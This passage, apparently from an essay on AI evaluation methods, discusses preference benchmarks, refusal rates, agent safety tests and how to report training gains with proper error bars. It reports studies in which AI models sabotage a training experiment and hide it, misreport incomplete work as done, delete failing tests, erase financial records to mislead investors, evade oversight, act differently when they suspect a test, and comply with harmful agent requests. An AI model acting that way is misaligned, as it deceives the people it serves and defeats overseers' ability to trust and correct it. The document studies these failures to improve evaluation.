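The table gives some of their results. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures that multiplies each benchmark's correlation with capability by Arena's, which is 0.62. The product is about the correlation one would expect between Arena scores and that benchmark if capability were the only link between them.

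| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Expected correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors vote for the model's answers | 0.62 | – |
| MT-Bench | a judge model grades the answers highly | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 | −0.19 |
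| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.41 |
| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.54 |

Capability alone could produce a correlation of 0.5 between votes and truthfulness, so such a correlation would not show that preference training makes models more truthful. By the same reasoning, the more popular models of 2024 should also have been the more sycophantic ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether it holds.

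In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 models from the same year, MT-Bench and Arena had a correlation of about 0.90, far above 0.49. So the two preference tests both measure something that the capability score doesn't. It could be real helpfulness, a style that both voters and GPT-4 rate highly, or skills such as writing that the 12 benchmarks don't cover.

### How much of a preference score is capability?

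Ren and colleagues conclude that preference benchmarks largely measure capability. They compare against the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which is 0.675, and call any correlation under 0.4 low. Arena's correlation with capability is 0.62, almost as high as that average.

This comparison is a little unfair to Arena. A single benchmark is noisier than a sum of 12, so two single benchmarks correlate less with each other than each does with the sum. The typical capability benchmark must have a correlation of about 0.84 with the capability score (the square root of 70.8%), partly because it is one of the 12 benchmarks in that score. Arena's correlation is well below that. The capability score shares about 62% of its variation with MT-Bench and 39% with Arena (the squared correlations). Even if all 26 models had Arena scores, the sample is so small that Arena's true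 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The conclusion is therefore fairly secure for MT-Bench and much less secure for Arena.

A high correlation with capability makes it harder to treat a higher score as progress in alignment. On these figures, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than its predecessor should score about 0.79 standard deviations higher on MT-Bench, even if nobody has worked on its honesty or values. MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.80 with the computing power used in training. If a company trains a larger model and presents its higher score as better alignment, the increase might only reflect the model's size.

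But this argument applies to comparisons between different models. Applying DPO to a single model often changes its capability very little. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, Arena-Hard scores rose sharply while knowledge scores fell slightly, so a gain in capability is unlikely to explain the rise, and style is a better explanation. Ren and colleagues discuss the rule of holding the model constant, but they expect researchers to abandon it once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in earlier work on robustness.

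Capability and helpfulness also ought to overlap, which is a good reply to the whole complaint. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact wants the right answer, and a model that can't give it can't help, however well aligned it is. The correlation also doesn't show why capability and safety go together. The companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, which would link the two even if they were separate qualities.

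I think the disagreement is mostly about who is asking.

Users benefit from fewer false answers whatever the cause, but a researcher who claims that a new technique made a model safer has to show an improvement beyond what the model's capability would predict. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing can also have a low correlation.

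The Center for AI Safety, which led the study, has since applied the distinction in its AI Dashboard. The dashboard, described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranks models separately on text, vision and risk, and bases the risk ranking on six tests of high-risk behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character*, a newer study, put 24 models through 904 multi-turn scenarios and graded their behaviour rather than marking answers right or wrong. It found a common factor across 37 behaviours, which could reflect good training but could also reflect capability or a judge model's general impression of each model.

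### How refusals fare in a vote

Safety tests reward a model for refusing some requests, while voters have reason to dislike refusals. Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered crowdworkers' ratings of an answer more than factual errors did.

If one of two otherwise equal models refuses 5% of prompts and gets only 20% of the votes on those, its win rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 48.5%. That puts it about 10 points below the other model on Arena's scale. It loses the same number of points whether it refused to write phishing emails, which is proper caution, or refused to explain how to kill weeds, which is a useless answer that should lower its score.

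It also matters who votes. On Arena, the person who asked for the phishing email is the one judging the refusal, and will presumably prefer the model that wrote it. A hired rater with instructions to put harmlessness first would choose the refusal. (Some of Arena's visitors may ask for harmful things only to test the models, and they might reward a refusal too.)

Harmful requests seem to be rare, however. For a safety test in December 2026, Arena selected 735 of them from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is 0.4%, though the true share may be higher if Arena kept only the clearest cases. If 0.4% of votes involve such requests, refusing them all would lower a model's preference score by less than one point, even if the model won only 20% of those votes.

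A developer who wants votes therefore has a strong reason to cut needless refusals and almost no direct reason to make a model help with phishing. But training that cuts needless refusals may also weaken refusals of harmful requests. The model's preference score will go up if it stops refusing harmless requests, even if it also becomes easier to misuse.

A test needs both harmful and harmless requests to show whether a model can tell them apart. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on December 1, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Even a plain average of the success rates on harmful and harmless requests would show whether a model can distinguish them, which preference votes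 can't do. A model that refused everything or nothing would score 50%, and only one that could tell the requests apart would score higher.

### Harmful requests to agents

In its December test, Arena gave 15 open-weight models, working as agents, 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. An agent can run code and use other tools, so it can carry out a harmful request as well as write about it. Each model attempted each request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models graded whether it had actually helped.

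On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often (3.6%), followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%). MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often (44.2%). Over five attempts, the average rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash reached 68.3%. These last two figures are presumably the share of requests on which a model complied at least once.

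Some increase is inevitable when a model gets five chances, and nobody argued with the models, although 凤凰网 describes the increase as safeguards loosening when someone keeps asking. If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying with any request on each run, it would comply at least once with 1 − 0.558⁵ = 95% of requests. The actual figure is much lower, so the model must be fairly consistent about which requests it accepts. An attacker still needs only one success, so the five-attempt figure is more relevant to security.

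Runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. This doesn't show that making models write first would make them safer, because a model that is going to refuse tends to begin by writing its refusal. More worrying, in 29.5% of cases a model took some action before refusing, and someone reading only the final message would count those cases as safe.

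Arena calls the test a preview and plans to run it on closed models next. The results so far don't show how the GPT, Claude or Gemini models would compare.

### Ninety thousand agent sessions

When agents misbehave, it is usually during ordinary work. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard based on people's own tasks, such as writing code, doing research and preparing documents. It assigns a model to each session at random, so no model gets easier tasks on average. Arena can then estimate a model's effect by taking its average result and subtracting the average for all models. If 64% of tasks succeed with one model and 60% succeed overall, that model's net improvement is 4 percentage points.

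Three of the five original signals come from users: whether they click approve, whether they praise or complain, and whether they accept a correction. The other two come from session records: how long the agent takes to recover from a failed command, and whether it calls tools that don't exist. The user signals are a kind of preference score for longer tasks and, like other preference scores, are limited to what people notice.

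Arena describes a failure it calls "bluffing", in which an agent presents a partly finished task as complete. Suppose two agents each fail to finish 10% of their tasks, and users approve of 90% of results that look complete and 50% of those that the agent admits are incomplete. The agent that admits its failures gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% approval, and the one that bluffs gets 90%, at least until users check the work.

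The Arena Alignment Index, published on October 8, 2026, directly measures misconduct by 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that alignment has improved from one generation to the next. Even the leading models still deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point. Laboratory tests with a few dozen runs are much less precise. The improvement across generations is harder to interpret because newer models are also more capable, which is the pattern Ren and colleagues warn about. However, their sycophancy result showed the opposite trend, with more capable models behaving worse.

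To test whether preferred models also behave better, one would compare the alignment index with Arena's text ranking from the same day. With 27 models, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.38 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the analysis would also have to allow for capability. Comparing lists with different dates or models can easily mislead. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), for example, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 22 with a lead of 107 points, but it came out six weeks after the alignment index and covers 69 models instead of 27.

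Session length complicates any such comparison. Agent sessions on Arena averaged about 16.5 tool calls in one week, and more than 3,400 sessions had very long chains of calls. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each call, it will do so at least once in 1.6% of sessions with 16 calls and in 18% of sessions with 200, simply because longer sessions give it more opportunities. A model that takes more steps to do the same work will also look worse when unauthorised actions are counted per session rather than per step, so it helps to report both rates.

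### What the final message leaves out

People who vote between two text answers judge what the models wrote, but when the models act as agents, the important facts are often in a file the voters never see.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office. A fictional founder who was closing his startup had GPT-5.5 notify 11 investors of a final payout based on $180,000. During later tasks, GPT-5.5 read files that recorded a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction to wait for her approval of the figure. An investor then wrote that the amount seemed low. The founder asked for a short, friendly reply, and GPT-5.5 drafted one that blamed ordinary closing costs and left out the transfer. It later removed the transfer from the company's records at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board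 minutes.

A rater shown just the request and the draft would probably have liked it. Nothing in the text reveals that it misleads the investor.

In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 went to the other extreme. It passed facts from the founder's laptop to the lawyer and, after he had told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the notice. Some people would call that honest and others a serious breach of trust. A test of conduct therefore needs an explicit standard for what an agent may do on its own, which a simple vote doesn't supply.

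Lynch and colleagues also placed models in a fictional AI laboratory and had them run a training experiment that the models had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one of these, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an action once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

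The researchers refined this scenario to produce failures, partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't measure how often such sabotage happens in real use. They are also very uncertain because each model had only 20 runs. A model that showed no hidden interference could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

Real sessions give a better idea of how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success in around 2% of them, and of evading oversight in about as many. One agent deleted a failing test that it couldn't convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. The problem persists in newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, gives Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%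 in November 2026.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of the test runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%, less than half the 10% that users would experience.

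Lynch and colleagues checked whether the models wrote that they might be in a test. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs, and models from other companies did so in at most two. Gemini behaved no better in the runs where it voiced suspicion. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. It may have been acting out a scenario it took to be fictional, in which case the result exaggerates the danger. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so a transcript that doesn't mention a test doesn't show that the model suspected nothing.

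Arena's visitors know that they are comparing models, and the models might be able to tell too. This probably matters little when someone asks for a recipe, but it matters more when conduct is being tested. For testing conduct, sessions in which people are doing their own work have an advantage over invented scenarios.

### Judges and rare failures

Tests of conduct also need judge models, because nobody can read 90,000 sessions. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify every run, including its own, and their error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes. The task is easier than choosing the better of two essays, because the judge can look for a particular action in the record. But the judge has to be very accurate, because the failures are rare.

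If 2% of sessions contain a severe failure, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the good sessions, it will flag 2.8% of all sessions, and about a third of those flags will be false alarms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a procedure designed particularly to avoid false alarms. For each behaviour, the judge follows a rubric, decides whether the behaviour occurred, and marks whether the decision was close. It calls a case severe only if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

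People can check the flagged sessions because there are few of them, but missed failures are harder to find. With the same invented error rates, only about one unflagged session in 500 contains a failure, so someone who reads 200 of them will probably find none. An evaluator can better estimate how often the judge misses failures by planting known ones in a few hundred recorded sessions and counting how many it catches.

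## Working through a reported gain step by step

Suppose a team reports that its new preference-training method raises the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.0% to 41.5% on the benchmark's 805 prompts, and calls the resulting model better aligned. Gains of this size are common. For example, *LSC-DPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, reports a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO, also a gain of 3.5 points.

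### How uncertain is 3.5 points?

A different set of 805 prompts would have given slightly different win rates. If every prompt is a win or a loss, a win rate p on n prompts has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 1.71 points for the old model and 1.74 for the new one. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(1.71² + 1.74²) = 2.4 points. The 95% interval for the gain extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1.3 to 8.3 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

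But both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt where the baseline's answer is weak helps both of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt, which gives a standard error of

√(SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × correlation × SE_old × SE_new)

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the error falls to 1.7 points and the interval runs from 0.1 to 6.9, which only just excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would include zero again. Readers can't work out the correlation from the two win rates alone, so the team should publish the paired interval.

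*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when a paper doesn't report the paired error of the difference between two models' scores. The paired error is about the same as the error of one model's score, which assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. The rule held for most of the tests Wang examined, but all of them had questions with correct answers, so it may be less accurate for win rates.

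Published errors are also worth checking against the formula. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists AlpacaEval errors for eight methods on each of two models, and nearly all match the formula. One method with a win rate of 30.43% has an error of 1.76 points, but 805 scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't give an error above 1.62. The paper's own method, with a win rate of 36.65%, has an error of 0.92, where the formula gives 1.70. At least the 1.76 figure must be a mistake, unless that method was tested on fewer prompts.

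### Repeated answers and training runs

The paired error comes from the choice of prompts and from randomness in the answers and verdicts. This randomness can be substantial on AlpacaEval 2, where *SGDPO* (2025) found that GPT's verdicts on identical answers varied notably more than on MT-Bench. Generating and judging several answers per prompt reduces the error from randomness but not the error from the choice of prompts.

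Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more variance than the choice of prompts. If it makes up two-thirds of the paired variance here, collecting four answers per prompt cuts the error from 1.72 to 1.72 × √(1/3 + 2/3 ÷ 4) = 1.2 points. Treating the 3,220 answers as if they came from 3,220 different prompts would give 0.9, which is too small. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature to make the answers less random, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the results vary more from prompt to prompt.

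The error from the choice of these 805 prompts matters only if the claim extends beyond them. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Calling a model better aligned is a claim about prompts in general.

A reported gain is also a claim about the training method, but training the same model twice with the same method gives different results because the random seed changes details such as the order of the data. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs, while Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found up to about 2 points on school mathematics problems. Li also found that a software fault had made runs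 with different seeds identical, so a spread of exactly zero is a warning sign.

The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and keeps the gain at 3.5.

| Design | Claim about | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| one answer per prompt, unpaired | these two models | 2.4 | −1.3 to 8.3 |
| one answer per prompt, paired | these two models | 1.7 | 0.1 to 6.9 |
| four answers per prompt, paired | these two models | 1.2 | 1.1 to 5.9 |
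| the same, with one training run per method | the methods | 2.4 | −1.3 to 8.3 |
| the same, with five training runs per method | the methods | 1.4 | 0.7 to 6.3 |

A single run can therefore show that one model beats another without showing that the method caused the difference. (With only five runs, the true interval is a little wider than the last row suggests, because five runs give a rough estimate of the spread.)

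### Other methods and the tuning of the old one

The team may have tried several methods and reported the best. The paired result has a p-value of about 0.04, so if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, but the Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of comparisons. If the team tested five methods, the threshold is 0.01 and the gain is no longer statistically significant.

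Li applied this correction to 20 versions of DPO, including the original, with five training runs each. The best version beat the original by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, but the correction requires a p-value below 0.0026 for 19 comparisons, so no version significantly outperformed the original. The correction is strict, and the 4.1-point gain may be real, but confirming it would take a new experiment on that version alone.

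A poorly tuned comparison model can produce a much larger false gain. In *LSC-DPO*'s results, raising DPO's starting β from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers its length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 10.4%, and at 0.8 the rate is 6.6%. The new method's lead over DPO is 3.5 points at 0.01 and 9.2 points at 0.05. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. After this tuning, the alternatives to DPO performed about as well as DPO or worse, and many of their reported advantages disappeared.

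### Length, judges and people

Suppose the team now tunes both methods equally, trains each five times and collects four answers per prompt. The gain is 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.2. The team can now claim that its method raises the win rate this judge gives on prompts like AlpacaEval's. (This result and those that follow are invented.)

The new answers are 8% longer, but the length-controlled gain is still 3.0 points (0.2 to 5.8), so length seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. If the controlled gain had been close to zero, the team could have claimed only that the judge liked the longer answers, unless it could show that the extra text was useful.

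A second judge, from an unrelated model family, gives a length-controlled gain of 1.9 points on the same answers. This is in the same direction as the first judge's result, but the interval (−0.9 to 4.7) includes zero. The team should report both figures and can describe the second as weak support. If the second judge had shown a clear loss, the claim would have applied only to the first judge's preferences.

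Collecting more verdicts from one judge would not have settled this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges score 4,676 Arena battles with five wordings of the judging prompt. With 2,000 battles per sample, the 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over all fifteen combinations only 78% of the time, because more data had only narrowed the interval around that one judge's scores. The average over all fifteen isn't the truth either, but combining the judges also raised agreement with human votes, by 5.5 points when they graded answers and 1.3 when they compared them in pairs.

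Next, people compare the old and new methods' answers, casting one blind vote on each of the 805 prompts. They choose the new method's answer 54% of the time (interval about 51% to 57%). The team can now claim that these raters slightly preferred its answers, and it can use the votes to correct the judges' win rates. A result below 50% would have overturned the claim, whatever the judges preferred.

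The team should calculate the sample size before collecting votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, it needs about 780 votes. For a preference of 52%, it needs about 4,900. An even split among 200 people would have been weak evidence that the methods were equally good.

### Fresh prompts and facts

The team then collects 1,600 new instructions that were not used to develop either method. Averaged over both judges, the length-controlled gain is 2.6 points (0.2 to 5.0), about the same as on the original prompts, so the team can extend its claim to new instructions of this kind. A gain near zero would have suggested overfitting to AlpacaEval. Even with unlimited prompts, the interval would be about ±1.9 points, because each method has only five training runs.

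Factual accuracy needs a separate test because a training setting that raises the win rate can lower performance on other measures. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest AlpacaEval win rate did 1.5% worse on general capability tests than the paper's own method.

Fact-checkers examine 400 answers from each method, with eight claims per answer, and find that 9.0% of claims are false with the old method and 9.4% with the new one. Before the test, the team had decided to accept a rise of up to 2 percentage points. If all 3,200 claims per method were independent, the confidence interval for the change would be −1.0 to 1.8 points, which is within the limit. But one misunderstanding can make several claims in an answer wrong, so the calculation should treat each answer as a cluster. Miller found that allowing for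 clusters made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Here, suppose it widens the interval to −1.6 to 2.4 points, which extends past the limit.

The team can therefore say that it found no clear loss of accuracy, but it cannot say that accuracy was maintained. If the difference stayed the same, checking 800 answers per method would narrow the interval enough to support that second claim. An interval entirely above 2 points would show an unacceptable loss and suggest that the voters had missed errors.

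*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets such limits in advance and adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If a team's procedure finds a significant difference in this test much more than 5% of the time, the procedure's intervals are too narrow.

### Sycophancy, variety and conduct

To test for sycophancy, the team describes each of 300 disputes to the models from both sides. The old method's models tell both people they did nothing wrong in 18% of disputes, compared with 26% for the new method's models. The paired confidence interval for the increase is about 4 to 12 percentage points. The team can no longer call its method better aligned without qualification, because the method made the models more sycophantic. A larger test with new disputes could overturn this finding. The team should also check whether the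 54% human preference came mostly from prompts in which the user expressed an opinion.

The new method also reduces variety. Ten answers to the same open-ended prompt now contain 3.1 different ideas on average, down from 3.9. This makes the model less useful for brainstorming, though it may not matter to someone who wants one reliable answer. The loss would be less serious if users could recover the missing ideas by asking for alternatives.

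To test safety, the team sends 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that look suspicious. Refusals of harmless requests fall from 12% to 7%, a clear improvement. Compliance with harmful requests rises from 6% to 7%, but the interval for that change is about ±3 points. The team can claim fewer needless refusals, but it can't rule out a small increase in harmful compliance. A clear increase would mean the method had made the models less cautious in general.

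Finally, each method's models complete 200 agent tasks in a sandbox, and none of the models takes an unauthorised action. The true rate of unauthorised actions could still be as high as 1.5% for either method, so this result doesn't show that either method's models are safe to use as agents. One serious violation would disprove a claim that the new method's models never act without permission.

The paper's abstract could now report that people slightly preferred the new method's answers, and that its models refused fewer harmless requests but were more sycophantic and gave less varied answers. This summary is less impressive than "better aligned", but much more useful to someone deciding whether to use the method.

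### A published example

Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* introduces MetaAPO, which trains on existing preference pairs and also has the model write new answers where a small network predicts they will help most. The table gives raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates for MetaAPO and PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

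| Starting model and reward model | PPO | MetaAPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, own reward model | 45.33% | 47.48% | +2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, own reward model | 48.52% | 49.14% | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, public reward model | 50.07% | 50.19% | +0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, public reward model | 48.11% | 52.62% | +4.51 |

The paper reports no standard errors or repeated training runs for these scores. By Wang's rule of thumb, each difference has an error of about 1.8 points, so only the last is clearly larger than noise, even before allowing for variation between runs. All four differences favour MetaAPO, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone, though they share prompts and a judge. MetaAPO's lead over plain DPO, 29 points on Llama with the first reward model, is far too large to be noise.

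Yang and colleagues handle length and formatting well by reporting length-controlled and style-controlled scores. In one case, with Llama and the public reward model, length control widens MetaAPO's win-rate lead over a competing method called SELM from less than 2 points to 14.

GPT-4o is the paper's only judge on all three benchmarks, and GPT-4 labelled the preference data, so the judge is related to the source of the training labels. This probably affects comparisons with the model before preference training more than comparisons between methods that used the same data. The Arena-Hard results would also be hard to reproduce, because the main text and the appendix name different baseline models.

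In a human study on 50 prompts, MetaAPO won 48% of comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 40%, while SELM won 34% and lost 62%. Counting each tie as half a win, MetaAPO scored 54% and SELM 36%. With only 50 prompts, the unpaired confidence interval for this 18-point gap is about ±18 points, so the study supports the automatic results but doesn't add much certainty.

The score on TruthfulQA, which measures factual accuracy, rose from 46.9% to 55.5%, while general knowledge hardly changed, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the gain. But SELM reached 55.2%, so the gain isn't specific to MetaAPO. The score on IFEval's checkable instructions fell from 71.0% to 68.2%. The paper doesn't test sycophancy, variety or agents, and its only evidence on safety is one example of the model refusing to help with tax fraud.

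The best-supported advantage is speed. MetaAPO took 186 minutes, compared with 936 for PPO, and its win rates were at least similar. Yang and colleagues also conclude from their examples that it can produce safer and more human-aligned answers, but that conclusion would need much broader tests.

### What to report

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, check automatic scores against human judgements and document each change to the procedure. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate paired and clustered errors and correct for multiple comparisons.

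A report of a preference gain should include:

- the exact claim, and the smallest gain that would matter
- the versions of the benchmark, judge, judging prompt and baseline model
- the number of prompts, answers per prompt and training runs
- the paired difference with its 95% interval, and how the calculation handles ties and clusters
- every method and setting tried, and how much tuning the comparison method received
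- raw and length-controlled win rates, with average answer lengths
- results from a second judge and from human raters, including who the raters were and what they were told
- all tests of accuracy, sycophancy, variety and safety, including those that got worse
- the answers and verdicts themselves, where privacy allows

The table gives the least evidence for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
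|---|---|
| This model scores higher on the benchmark | a paired interval above zero, with the same judge and baseline for both models |
| This training method is better at raising the score | several training runs per method, equal tuning, and a correction for the number of methods tried |
| The gain isn't just length | a length-controlled gain, or human votes on answers edited to similar lengths |
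| People prefer the answers | blind human votes on enough prompts to detect the expected gain |
| Our users will prefer the product | votes from those users on fresh prompts, with the product's own instructions and tools |
| The answers are more accurate | fact-checking with sources, with errors clustered by answer |
| Nothing important got worse | a limit for each quality, set in advance, with the whole interval inside it |
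| The model is less sycophantic | matched prompts that change only the user's opinion or side |
| The model handles harmful requests better | lower compliance with harmful requests, without more refusals of harmless ones |
| The model behaves better as an agent | records of many realistic tasks, and a judge with known error rates |
| The model is better aligned | separate evidence on helpfulness, honesty and harm, including behaviour when the model has no reason to think anyone is checking |
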